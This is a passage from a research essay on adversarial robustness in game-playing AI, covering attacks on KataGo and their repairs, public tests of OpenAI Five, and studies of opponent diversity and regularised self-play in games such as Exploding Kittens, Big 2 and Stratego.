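Wu began repairing KataGo soon after the attack became public. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from positions Wu had picked by hand from the attacker's games, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the known attack won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

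In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on later versions and tried two others. They trained another ring attack and a completely different "gift" attack against KataGo from December 2023. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marked the forbidden moves.

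Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. By May 2024, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's from 91% to 0%. The researchers trained another attacker, which made bigger rings and won 75% of games.

The second repair automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. With modest search, the final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. It probably kept the ability to beat them because its training data still included games from every round.

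The researchers then trained three attackers against this final version. One continued the series. The "atari" attacker started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' attacker that did not yet use rings, and the "stall" attacker started from the finished version of that same attacker.

The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimate that the program was slightly superhuman at 65,536 visits.

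All three repairs failed against new attackers:

| Program | New attacker | Attacker's win rate (program's visits) | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
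| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Stall | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last figure looks odd because the attacker started with all the training from earlier research on attacking KataGo. Adapting it to the vision transformer took less computing than training the transformer. Even before it was adapted, the attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

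The repairs made attacks harder. Two of the three attackers against the nine-round version stopped working when it searched more, and the researchers could not say whether longer training would have made them work. The nine-round version was also a little weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. But an amateur can defend against all of these attacks nearly every time, and Pelrine reproduced several of them by hand. Pelrine's bigger ring beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

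The vision transformer and a convolutional program trained for comparison both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got better at Go. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in early versions of KataGo. They attributed this to weaker players making many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happen to save them. Stronger players omit these moves because they usually waste a turn.

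### Whether more varied attackers would help

Training KataGo against an attack protected it from that attack, and took much less compute than training the attackers. Over the nine rounds, the defences took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to train, and the attackers took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks may fully defend it. The difficulty is covering attacks nobody has found yet.

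One of their comparisons suggests that protection can extend to unfamiliar attackers. They tested the versions from all nine rounds against the ring attacker they had trained separately to beat the December 2023 KataGo. Defence against it improved steadily over the first four rounds, then stayed about the same. The final version lost only 5% of games to this attacker, which it had never faced. That is encouraging, but it's an easier test than facing an attacker trained to beat the final version.

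The attackers in the nine rounds varied little. Each exploited a ring and continued from the previous attacker, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters repeatedly started afresh. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences were enough for the attack to work on KataGo again, although people regard the rings as versions of one trick, and a person who knows how to stop one almost certainly knows how to stop them all.

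Changing the starting point did not always produce a new kind of attack. The gift and atari attackers both started from the same early attacker, but only the gift attacker found an attack that doesn't target rings. Wu confirmed in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the nonprofit FAR.AI, that the atari attack and the attack on the vision transformer both still target rings.

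Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might find such attacks automatically and train Go programs to defeat them, but they did not test it. Training their attackers took an average of 568 GPU-days per round. At that rate, 100 rounds would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than their estimate for all of KataGo's training up to May 2024. They recommend finding ways to train varied attackers with less compute.

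Extra variety in training seems to have fixed at least one weakness in Go programs. Early versions of KataGo misplayed a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, and Wu corrected this by starting some training games from positions in that opening. Tseng and colleagues did not have access to those positions when they trained the vision transformer. Ryan Li, a professional player, chose the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early advantage and won. He agreed to avoid the opening in a second game and lost. Two games are weak evidence, but they are consistent with how KataGo played the opening before Wu added the positions. Adding positions worked much better for this opening than for rings, perhaps because an opening has fewer important variations.

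### Whether the network can recognise a ring

The other explanation is that the network has no adequate internal representation of a ring, so it treats each variation as a separate problem. More varied opponents would then teach it to handle more patterns without teaching it what the patterns have in common.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from changing a single stone. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning because White's ring could not escape. At 512 visits, the vision transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. A general inability to judge large groups would not explain such a big change.

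To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the original KataGo's internal activity in positions with a ring and in nearly identical positions without one. A few channels in layer 26 differed strongly across the whole board. Wu's training on hand-picked positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests that the training affected the right part of the network, although the original error may begin in an earlier layer.

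The vision transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolution is the main cause. It does not rule out neural networks in general as a cause, because a deeper transformer or another design might do better. Tseng and colleagues mention a network combining convolution and a transformer, which other researchers found more robust but still vulnerable. They think self-play is a likely cause.

The two explanations are compatible. A network may learn a shortcut that misjudges rings because self-play never corrects it, and the shortcut may then be hard to remove with further training. The value of diversity here depends on whether protection against unseen rings keeps improving as the training examples become more varied. Researchers could test this by training on many kinds of ring while holding others back. If performance on the held-back rings stopped improving well below amateur level, adding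 more opponents of the same sort would probably not be worthwhile. The nine rounds are too narrow a sample to settle this, but KataGo's repeated failure on variations that people find trivial makes it doubtful that variety alone would be enough.

### Human players in 2026

Two news stories from the summer of 2026 describe very different ways for people to beat a Go program. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) says KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus extra time.

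Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, this time to settle a large part of the board early and protect the lead. Shin won that game with careful, conventional play, then won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost all three games to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he described making messy moves that the program passively follows until it collapses, and said this could work even after giving the program nine stones. Ke attributed the method to a bug that people had found by playing very weak programs against strong ones. His account closely matches the ring attack, though a livestream remark is weak evidence that the fault remains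 in any particular version of KataGo.

The handicaps show roughly how large the weakness was. Shin needed two extra stones to win a match by playing well. Pelrine had earlier exploited the weakness to beat a KataGo program even after giving it nine extra stones, although that was an older version playing under different conditions.

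## Performance against unfamiliar opponents

The opponents that beat KataGo had trained against it or studied games it had lost. Yang and colleagues' fourth claim is that diversity in training keeps an agent's performance robust in a more ordinary situation, when it meets a type of opponent it has never played. Researchers use "robust" for results from three different tests, and an agent can do very well on one and badly on another.

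### Three ways to test a finished agent

All three tests use an agent that has stopped learning:

- For an average result, researchers play it against a set of held-out opponents and average its scores.
- For a worst result, they play the same games but report the score against whichever opponent did best.
- For an adaptive test, they let an opponent practise against the agent or study its games first.

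Suppose an agent wins 99% of games against each of 19 held-out opponents but only 10% against a twentieth. Its average win rate is about 95% and its lowest is 10%. If the researchers had left out the twentieth opponent, both figures would be 99%, but an adaptive opponent might still find the weakness. AlphaStar's validation agents had this problem. One of them used a cannon rush, but people still beat AlphaStar with that strategy.

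*Alpha-Kitten* reports a gap between average and worst results, though among agents of the same kind playing one another. In a tournament of 50 agents, the agent with the highest overall win rate (58.5%) won only 37% of its games against its hardest opponent. The undefeated champion of a later playoff won 57.0% overall and at least 49% against every opponent. The champion looks like the safer choice against an unfamiliar opponent.

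An agent that nobody can exploit may still score poorly on average. Uniformly random play in rock-paper-scissors, for example, only ties on average, even against weak opponents. In a zero-sum game, an agent's score against a perfect attacker is a lower bound on its average and worst results, because no opponent can do better than a best response. But in a symmetric game that bound is never higher than a tie, and real attackers are far from perfect, so scores against them can overestimate it.

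Chance also distorts an agent's worst result more than its average. If an agent's true win rate is 80% against each of ten opponents, and it plays each of them 20 times, its lowest measured win rate will typically be about 66%. Adding opponents of the same strength would lower that figure further.

### How OpenAI Five trained

Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, as support for diversity. In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, each player controlling a hero with its own abilities. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a single training run that lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team. The program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed a few items from the game.

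The program learned without records of human games. It still benefited from its developers' knowledge of Dota 2, which they used to design rewards for things like collecting resources and to write fixed rules for buying items.

In 80% of training games, the program played against its latest version. In the other 20% it played a past version, so that it would not forget how to handle older strategies. Each past version i had a quality score, qᵢ, which determined its chance of selection:

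pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / Σ e^(qⱼ)

Every ten iterations of training, the current agent joined the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. If the current agent lost to version i, that version's score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

N is the number of versions in the pool. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for some versions being selected less often than others. A version half as likely to be selected loses twice as much score for each defeat, so over many games its score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current agent beats it. Suppose a pool stays at 100 versions, and the current agent beats one in 90% of games and another in 50%. If both start with the same score, then after 25,000 games against the pool, the harder opponent is about 2.7 times as likely to be selected as the easier one.

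Like AlphaStar's rule, this one gives more games to opponents that still beat the agent. But the pool contained only earlier versions of the same agent, and no exploiters. Older versions dropped out of use while the agent was improving quickly, but many more stayed in use later, when progress slowed.

### Randomising the game

OpenAI also added variety by changing the game itself:

- Heroes started with slightly different levels, amounts of gold, speeds and other attributes.
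- The training program picked each team at random. Seventeen heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five.
- It swapped, added or removed some of the items that a hero would normally buy.
- It assigned each hero to some of the map's three main paths, or lanes, and penalised heroes for leaving them.
- It gave Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, anywhere from zero to full health.

Neither the lane assignments nor the changes to Roshan's health required a different opponent. The lane assignments were a response to all five heroes travelling together down one lane and fighting whoever they met, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. Changing Roshan's health helped agents learn the niche skill of fighting Roshan. Agents that met Roshan only at full strength would have learned to stay away before they were good enough to win, whereas a weakened Roshan gave them a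 reason to keep trying.

Berner and colleagues write that "sufficiently diverse training games are necessary" for robustness against people's varied strategies. That may be right, but their experiments don't establish it. They tested the lane assignments and found little benefit. Their other experiments changed factors such as the batch size, the age of the training data and the number of heroes, but not the 80/20 split or the rule for choosing past opponents, so they don't isolate the effect of opponent diversity. These experiments were also small, covered only about the first week of training, and measured skill against fixed reference agents.

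OpenAI Five lost both its games at Dota 2's world championship in August 2018. OpenAI (2019) attributed the program's later success mainly to an eightfold increase in training compute.

Training with a wider variety of heroes also slowed learning. In short experiments, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%. But when OpenAI tried to train its full-scale agent with up to 25 heroes, its play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks and was improving too slowly to be ready for a match against professionals, so OpenAI went back to 17 heroes.

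### The champions and the public

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in both games of a best-of-three match. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose an unusual line-up to exploit the program's supposed trouble with early ambushes and random behaviour. The sides were competitive at first, but the program won the larger fights, and OG had very little time to learn over two games.

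The program had struggled from a bad starting position in an earlier exhibition. In August 2018 it won a best-of-three match against strong players, but lost the third game after the audience deliberately picked awkward heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018).

The day after the OG match, Irpan (2019), in *openai finals*, predicted that somebody would find a "cheese strategy", a simple trick that OpenAI Five handled badly. OpenAI already knew that its earlier program for one-on-one Dota 2 was exploitable, and it opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days partly to see whether the new one was too.

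In those four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 to 29 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some right after choosing heroes. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The lower figure probably understates its strength, because people mostly gave up when they were losing.

This is an extremely good average against unfamiliar opponents, but it is much weaker as an adaptive test because the average team played only 2.3 games.

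### The teams that kept winning

A few teams almost certainly found a way to win repeatedly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won 10 of the 42 games, and three others won three in a row. If every team had a 1% chance of winning each game, three straight wins would happen about once in a million attempts. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes streaks of up to ten games. Even a team with a 50% chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

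OpenAI had switched off learning, so every team faced the same version of the program. WIN.gg reports that teams responded by repeating their most successful patterns of play. Neither outlet describes these patterns.

It took about 459 games for any team to beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots. ONE Esports' *openais bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in dota 2* reported that the first winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which needed 45 minutes. If the repeat winners also needed professional skill, the bots' weakness was less serious than KataGo's trouble with rings, which an amateur can learn to exploit. But the public had only four days to play the bots and, unlike Pelrine in Go, had no computer-trained attacker to copy.

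The ten games that one team won barely affected the overall win rate, which was 99.4% and would have been 99.6% without them. The overall rate was almost useless for predicting that team's later games.

OpenAI Five's worst known opponent was Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch by nearly the same method, in the final version of the environment and with about a fifth of the computing power. Rerun eventually beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games, although OpenAI Five won 99% of its games against the public. Rerun was probably just a better player, in which case the result doesn't point to a systematic weakness. Even so, the two results show that an average win rate over held-out opponents depends heavily on which opponents are included.

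### Twelve hours of capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind gave people more time to adapt in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019). They trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent played with and against others from the population on randomly generated maps.

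The trained agents then played in a tournament with 40 people, as both teammates and opponents, on maps new to the agents. The agents won more often than strong human players did. People also rated them as more collaborative than human teammates, although cooperating with unfamiliar teammates is a separate problem from competing against unfamiliar opponents.

In the adaptive test, two professional game testers played repeatedly against the same pair of agents and could talk to each other during games. After 12 hours of practice, the testers won 25% of their games. This is good evidence that the agents had no weakness that two skilled people could quickly find and exploit, though that rate is well above zero and longer practice might have raised it.

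The population supplied varied teammates as well as varied opponents, and weaker agents copied the networks and training settings of stronger ones. Training also adjusted each agent's own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag, and the random maps added further variety. Any of these could have made the agents robust, so their robustness is better evidence that the whole system works than that diverse opponents help.

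### More games against fixed opponents

In 2026, several smaller studies changed the training opponents more directly. The cleanest comparison is in *Alpha-Kitten*, where two training recipes for the card game Exploding Kittens differ in a single setting. In both, the agents first copied six teachers and then played 1.25 million league games against past versions of themselves and 30 fixed opponents, including the teachers, a rule-based program and one that plays at random.

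The league kept adding past versions, so the fixed opponents made up less and less of the pool. One recipe counteracted this by restricting 40% of its opponent choices to the fixed opponents. Late in training, its agents still played fixed opponents in about 58% of their games. The researcher has no matching figure for the ordinary recipe, because the training program did not yet record it.

The table also includes a third recipe, whose agents copied six versions of a single algorithm:

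| | Ordinary league | More fixed opponents | Teachers from one algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against two language models | 85.2% | 92.7% | 88.4% |
| Win rate against random play | 89.7% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Win rate against the rule-based program | 95.4% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Average rank among 20 trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 | 5.4 |

The training recipe with more fixed opponents ranked first of five against each of the four unfamiliar opponents, two of them language models. It ranked near the bottom against the other trained agents. The researcher's explanation is that agents that mostly play their own past versions learn to beat strong players that play like them, while agents that keep meeting fixed opponents learn to handle other styles.

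This is plausible, but the outsiders were neither very unfamiliar nor very strong. The random and rule-based programs were both in the training pool, so only the two language models were clearly new. Against random play, Qwen3-30B won 50% of its games and Gemma-4-31B won 66%. The study mostly measures how reliably an agent beats weak players, and provides little evidence of how the agents would do against a strong player with an unfamiliar style.

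The sample of training runs is also small, with one random seed per recipe. The three agents representing the recipe with more fixed opponents are saved versions from the same run. The difference between 85.2% and 92.7% was measured over thousands of games, so luck in the cards is unlikely to explain it, but chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out.

### Old opponents in Big 2

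*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) reports a different result in a four-player game where the first to play all their cards wins. Patwa trained agents against copies of their current version, a mixture that included up to 20 saved past versions, or a hand-written program called Smart. Each run lasted 320,000 games and took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop.

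Patwa then tested every agent against three hand-written opponents. In each game, the agent played against three copies of the same opponent, so a 25% win rate would mean the agent was no better than its opponents. Training used either PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, or Monte Carlo Q, which learns to estimate how well each possible move will turn out.

| Method and training opponents | Random | Greedy | Smart |
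|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current version | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, past versions included | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current version | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, past versions included | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Training only against the current version worked best in every column, even beating training against Smart when the test opponent was Smart. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, while a current copy improves along with the learner and keeps exposing mistakes that still matter. Past versions make the training more varied, but the learner can already punish many of their mistakes.

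The agents trained by self-play had not met these opponents in training, so the result is weak evidence against the fourth claim, at least for small budgets. PPO agents trained by self-play alone had an advantage of 1 to 3 percentage points over those that also played past versions, and with 1,000 games per test, chance alone could produce differences of that size. The gaps for Monte Carlo Q were larger, but each figure comes from a single training run.

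The comparison also gave self-play more training data. Every run had the same number of games, but the learner trained only on the current version's decisions. The current version played all four seats in self-play, and fewer when past versions or Smart took some of them. A fairer test would match the number of decisions, and a longer one would show whether past versions become more useful later.

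### Programs that language models rewrote

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, report the largest difference between familiar and unfamiliar opponents. They used language models to rewrite Python programs for a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three simulated boats. Their system, FAMOU, started from four hand-written strategies and made three changes to the usual procedure:

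- Whenever it found a new champion, it added that program to the opponents that later candidates had to face.
- It doubled the weight of the opponent that the champion found hardest.
- It tested promising programs in 20 games per opponent, because scores from three games had almost no relation to scores from longer tests.

They compared it with two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which kept the same opponents throughout. The final test used five opponents from training and five held-out ones. These are average win rates over three runs:

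| System | Language model | Familiar opponents | Held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against familiar opponents and far worse against new ones. Testing only against the training opponents would have led to choosing the wrong system. ShinkaEvolve rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones and keeps several separate populations, so its own programs were quite varied. This suggests that variety among candidates is a poor substitute for variety among opponents.

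The comparison doesn't prove that adding opponents helped FAMOU against unfamiliar ones, because FAMOU also differed from the other systems in other ways. All the systems ran for 400 rounds, but FAMOU's longer tests used extra computing. When Li and colleagues removed the growing set of opponents, FAMOU's combined score for wins and scoring margin fell from 0.521 to 0.450. Removing the longer tests lowered it further, to 0.385. Each of these checks was a single run, and the score mixes familiar and held-out opponents, so it's unclear which change helped against unfamiliar opponents. The longer tests, which were used to choose winners more carefully, may have mattered at least as much as the added opponents.

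The average again hides some bad matchups. With DeepSeek, FAMOU won 68.0% of its games overall and more than 70% against eight of the ten opponents, so it must have averaged below 60% against the other two. If it had won 80% against each of the eight, it would have averaged 20% against those two.

All five held-out opponents were hand-written programs, like most of the training opponents. The researchers also entered a FAMOU strategy in a competition against other teams' entries. It came first in the round with real hardware and third in simulation, which is encouraging because the researchers hadn't chosen these opponents.

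### Recognising a new opponent

Training with varied opponents may not help much if the agent can't tell which type it is facing. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that try to infer this during a game. Its method, MIX, learns to predict the opponents' actions, what the opponents can see, the future state of the game and the agent's own future rewards. It combines the information behind these predictions using weights it learns for each game, and passes the result to the agent's policy.

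The researchers tested MIX against opponents at three levels of diversity in two games. In one, the agent has to touch exactly one of three predators at a time. In the other, two agents compete for food but sometimes have to cooperate to collect it. The researchers trained the opponents one after another, giving each a bonus for choosing actions differently from the average of the earlier opponents. A larger bonus produced a more diverse set.

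All the methods generally did worse against unseen opponents than against familiar ones. MIX matched or beat the alternatives in most settings, and its advantage was most noticeable against highly diverse opponents. A simple classifier could identify a familiar opponent from MIX's internal representation far more often than chance.

In this experiment, the diversity of the training and test opponents changed together, so the results don't isolate the effect of training. An agent that trained with highly diverse opponents also faced highly diverse opponents in the test. If its score was lower, the test may have been harder. A better experiment would train agents at each level of diversity and then test all of them against the same held-out opponents.

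Unseen opponents also differ in whether they require a new counter-strategy. The experiments included Kuhn poker, where the possible opponents fall into six groups and a single counter-strategy beats every opponent in a given group. The test used one unseen opponent from each group. An agent that had already learned the six counter-strategies would only need to work out which one to use, which is much easier than responding to an entirely new attack in StarCraft.

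### Strength among peers and robustness to outsiders

One reason to expect a trade-off is that games against outsiders take training time away from games against strong peers. Choosing the training opponents therefore partly means choosing which opponents the agent should beat. Suppose an agent can learn one of two styles. The first wins 55% of games against peers and 85% against outsiders, while the second wins 48% and 94%. Training that maximises the average win rate will favour the first style if outsiders make up less than about 44% of the games, and the second if they make up more.

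*Alpha-Kitten* fits this pattern when we compare recipes, but less well when we compare individual agents. The champion, which beat all 19 other trained agents in the playoff, also won 92.2% of its games against the language models. The best agents with more fixed opponents won 92.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Across all 20 agents, the correlation between rank among peers and rank against the language models was only −0.12. If becoming stronger against peers made agents weaker against outsiders, the correlation should be strongly negative.

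Of the six combinations of system and language model, FAMOU with DeepSeek did best against the held-out opponents, and this did not seem to make it weaker against its peers. When the researchers played the best programs from all six against one another, it had the highest average win rate, 69.8%. In Big 2, agents trained only against their current version did better against outsiders than agents that also trained against past versions, so the extra variety did not make them more robust.

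The trade-off is probably real for some agents with limited training, but little evidence suggests that it is a general rule. The evidence for the fourth claim is promising but thin. *Alpha-Kitten* and the Big 2 study each have one run per condition, FAMOU has three, and all of them report results against opponents that did not adapt. Training against a diverse set of opponents might improve an agent's average performance against unfamiliar ones and still leave a weakness that an opponent could find by searching for it, as happened in Go.

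Giving agents more information about their opponents might also reduce the conflict. In the example above, an agent that could recognise outsiders early in a game could play the second style against them and the first against its peers. The *Alpha-Kitten* agents had little chance to do this because the training program never filled in the 96 network inputs reserved for a history of each opponent's play.

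## Other ways to get variety and robustness

In Big 2, agents that trained only against their current version did better than agents that also trained against older versions. In hide-and-seek, a single policy trained in randomised arenas went through six stages of skill. Such results suggest that the benefits Yang and colleagues expect from diversity may not require a deliberately diverse population. This objection has become much stronger since 2021, because agents trained without such a population have done very well in board games with hidden pieces, simulated driving and a cooperative cooking game.

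### Damping the cycle

Self-play goes round in circles in rock-paper-scissors because the learner switches completely to whatever beats its latest strategy. One remedy keeps the same opponent but makes such a complete switch costly. The training program subtracts a penalty when the learner's policy differs from a reference policy, which is often random play. Researchers call this regularisation. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a method called magnetic mirror descent, which chooses the new policy π that maximises:

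average score of π − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The reference policy is ρ, and α sets how strongly the penalty pulls the learner towards it. The current policy is π_t, and a small η heavily penalises large changes to it.

In rock-paper-scissors, the pull towards random play can stop the cycle on its own. The best reply then gives each move a probability proportional to e^(payoff/α), where the payoff is that move's average score against the opponent. Suppose α is 1, and a learner that starts with rock replies to its own latest strategy in every round:

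| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability | Reply without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | Rock |
| 1 | 24% | 67% | 9% | 0.42 | Paper |
| 2 | 17% | 36% | 47% | 0.19 | Scissors |
| 3 | 36% | 24% | 39% | 0.15 | Rock |
| 4 | 38% | 32% | 29% | 0.09 | Paper |
| 5 | 32% | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | Scissors |

Without the penalty, exploitability stays at 1. With it, the learner still leans towards whatever beats its last strategy, but by less each time, and it spirals in towards the even mixture. If α is only 0.5, the learner keeps circling unless it also takes smaller steps, for example by moving halfway to each new reply. This is why the formula also limits the size of each change.

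Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved a more general version of this in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. They studied a common family of learning rules in games whose equilibrium uses every action. Without a penalty, the learners keep returning close to where they started. Adding a penalty makes them converge, but to the equilibrium of a slightly different game.

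That difference doesn't show in rock-paper-scissors, because random play is already the equilibrium. It matters in RPS-X, which adds a fourth move, X, that beats each of the others by 0.4. With α at 1 and random play as the reference, the learner settles on playing X only 33% of the time, when it should always play it.

Perolat and colleagues solve this by making the learner's policy the new reference each time it settles, then continuing training. In RPS-X, each repeat multiplies the odds of X over each of the other moves by e^0.4, or about 1.5, so the learner chooses X 95% of the time after settling ten times and 99.9% after twenty. Unlike PSRO, this method doesn't have to collect the other three moves first. It stores only one old policy and never plays against it.

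These proofs apply to idealised learning rules. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first convergence proof for a policy-gradient method, the ordinary kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts action probabilities directly. They proved that the best version found during training approaches the penalised equilibrium, which is weaker than proving that the final version does.

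### Stratego

DeepMind used the moving reference on a large scale in DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepNash learned by self-play, without using human games or searching ahead. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it won over 97% of its games against existing programs. It also won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon, which put it third in the rankings there.

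The Gravon result is weaker than it looks. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), most serious players had left the site by then. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a flaw and keep exploiting it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it won. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they have an interest in criticising DeepNash, but AlphaStar's games were also anonymous and had the same problem.

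Ataraxos, the program by Sokota and colleagues, also learns by penalised self-play. It starts with a strong penalty and large changes to its policy, then reduces both. They found that weakening the penalty too quickly sped up early progress but made the program predictable, less able to learn and often easy to exploit. When it plays, Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces and tries out possible continuations before each move.

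Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had time to prepare between games and earned a bonus for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) notes that no earlier program had beaten top players by a large margin.

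This is strong evidence of robustness by the field's standards, because Niemeijer had the opportunity and the incentive to find a weakness. It doesn't rule out a flaw like KataGo's trouble with rings, and a newly trained attacker would be a harder test.

Ataraxos can be roughly compared with Pipeline PSRO, a population method. In Barrage Stratego, the version with eight pieces each, Pipeline PSRO had beaten only fairly weak programs. Even without using search to look ahead, Ataraxos won 50-game matches against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. With search, it then won a second match against Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, 31 games to 14 with 5 draws.

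### Population methods under equal conditions

It is hard to compare training methods using different programs from different years. Rudolph and colleagues tested the methods directly. They noticed that papers usually include plain policy-gradient self-play only as a weak baseline, and suspected that researchers hadn't tuned it properly.

The study compared three policy-gradient methods with a neural version of fictitious play, PSRO and two other specialised algorithms. It used new software that calculates exploitability exactly in five games, each with millions of situations that the players can tell apart. Four were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves, and the fifth was Liar's Dice. Each algorithm was tuned by trying 50 settings per game. The study took about 7,000 training runs and over 345,000 processor-hours.

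None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the policy-gradient methods. PSRO did poorly in three of the games. In one version of Hex, it reached an equilibrium in some runs but not in others with the same settings. Fictitious play came close to the policy-gradient methods in a few cases.

The tuning results may be the most important part. The policy-gradient methods worked best with an entropy bonus (which acts much like a penalty for moving away from random play) between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Some earlier experiments in which a population beat self-play may therefore have used far too little regularisation in self-play.

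The study is weaker evidence against diversity than it first seems, because Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO, not the versions with a diversity bonus. They also trained PSRO's best responses with DQN, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action, so the comparison changed the learning algorithm as well as the choice of opponents. They stopped every run after 10 million steps, which disadvantages a method that must train a new policy in every round, and they acknowledge that more training might change the results. Running PSRO with the same well-tuned policy-gradient learner would better isolate whether the population helps.

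### A strategy game without old opponents

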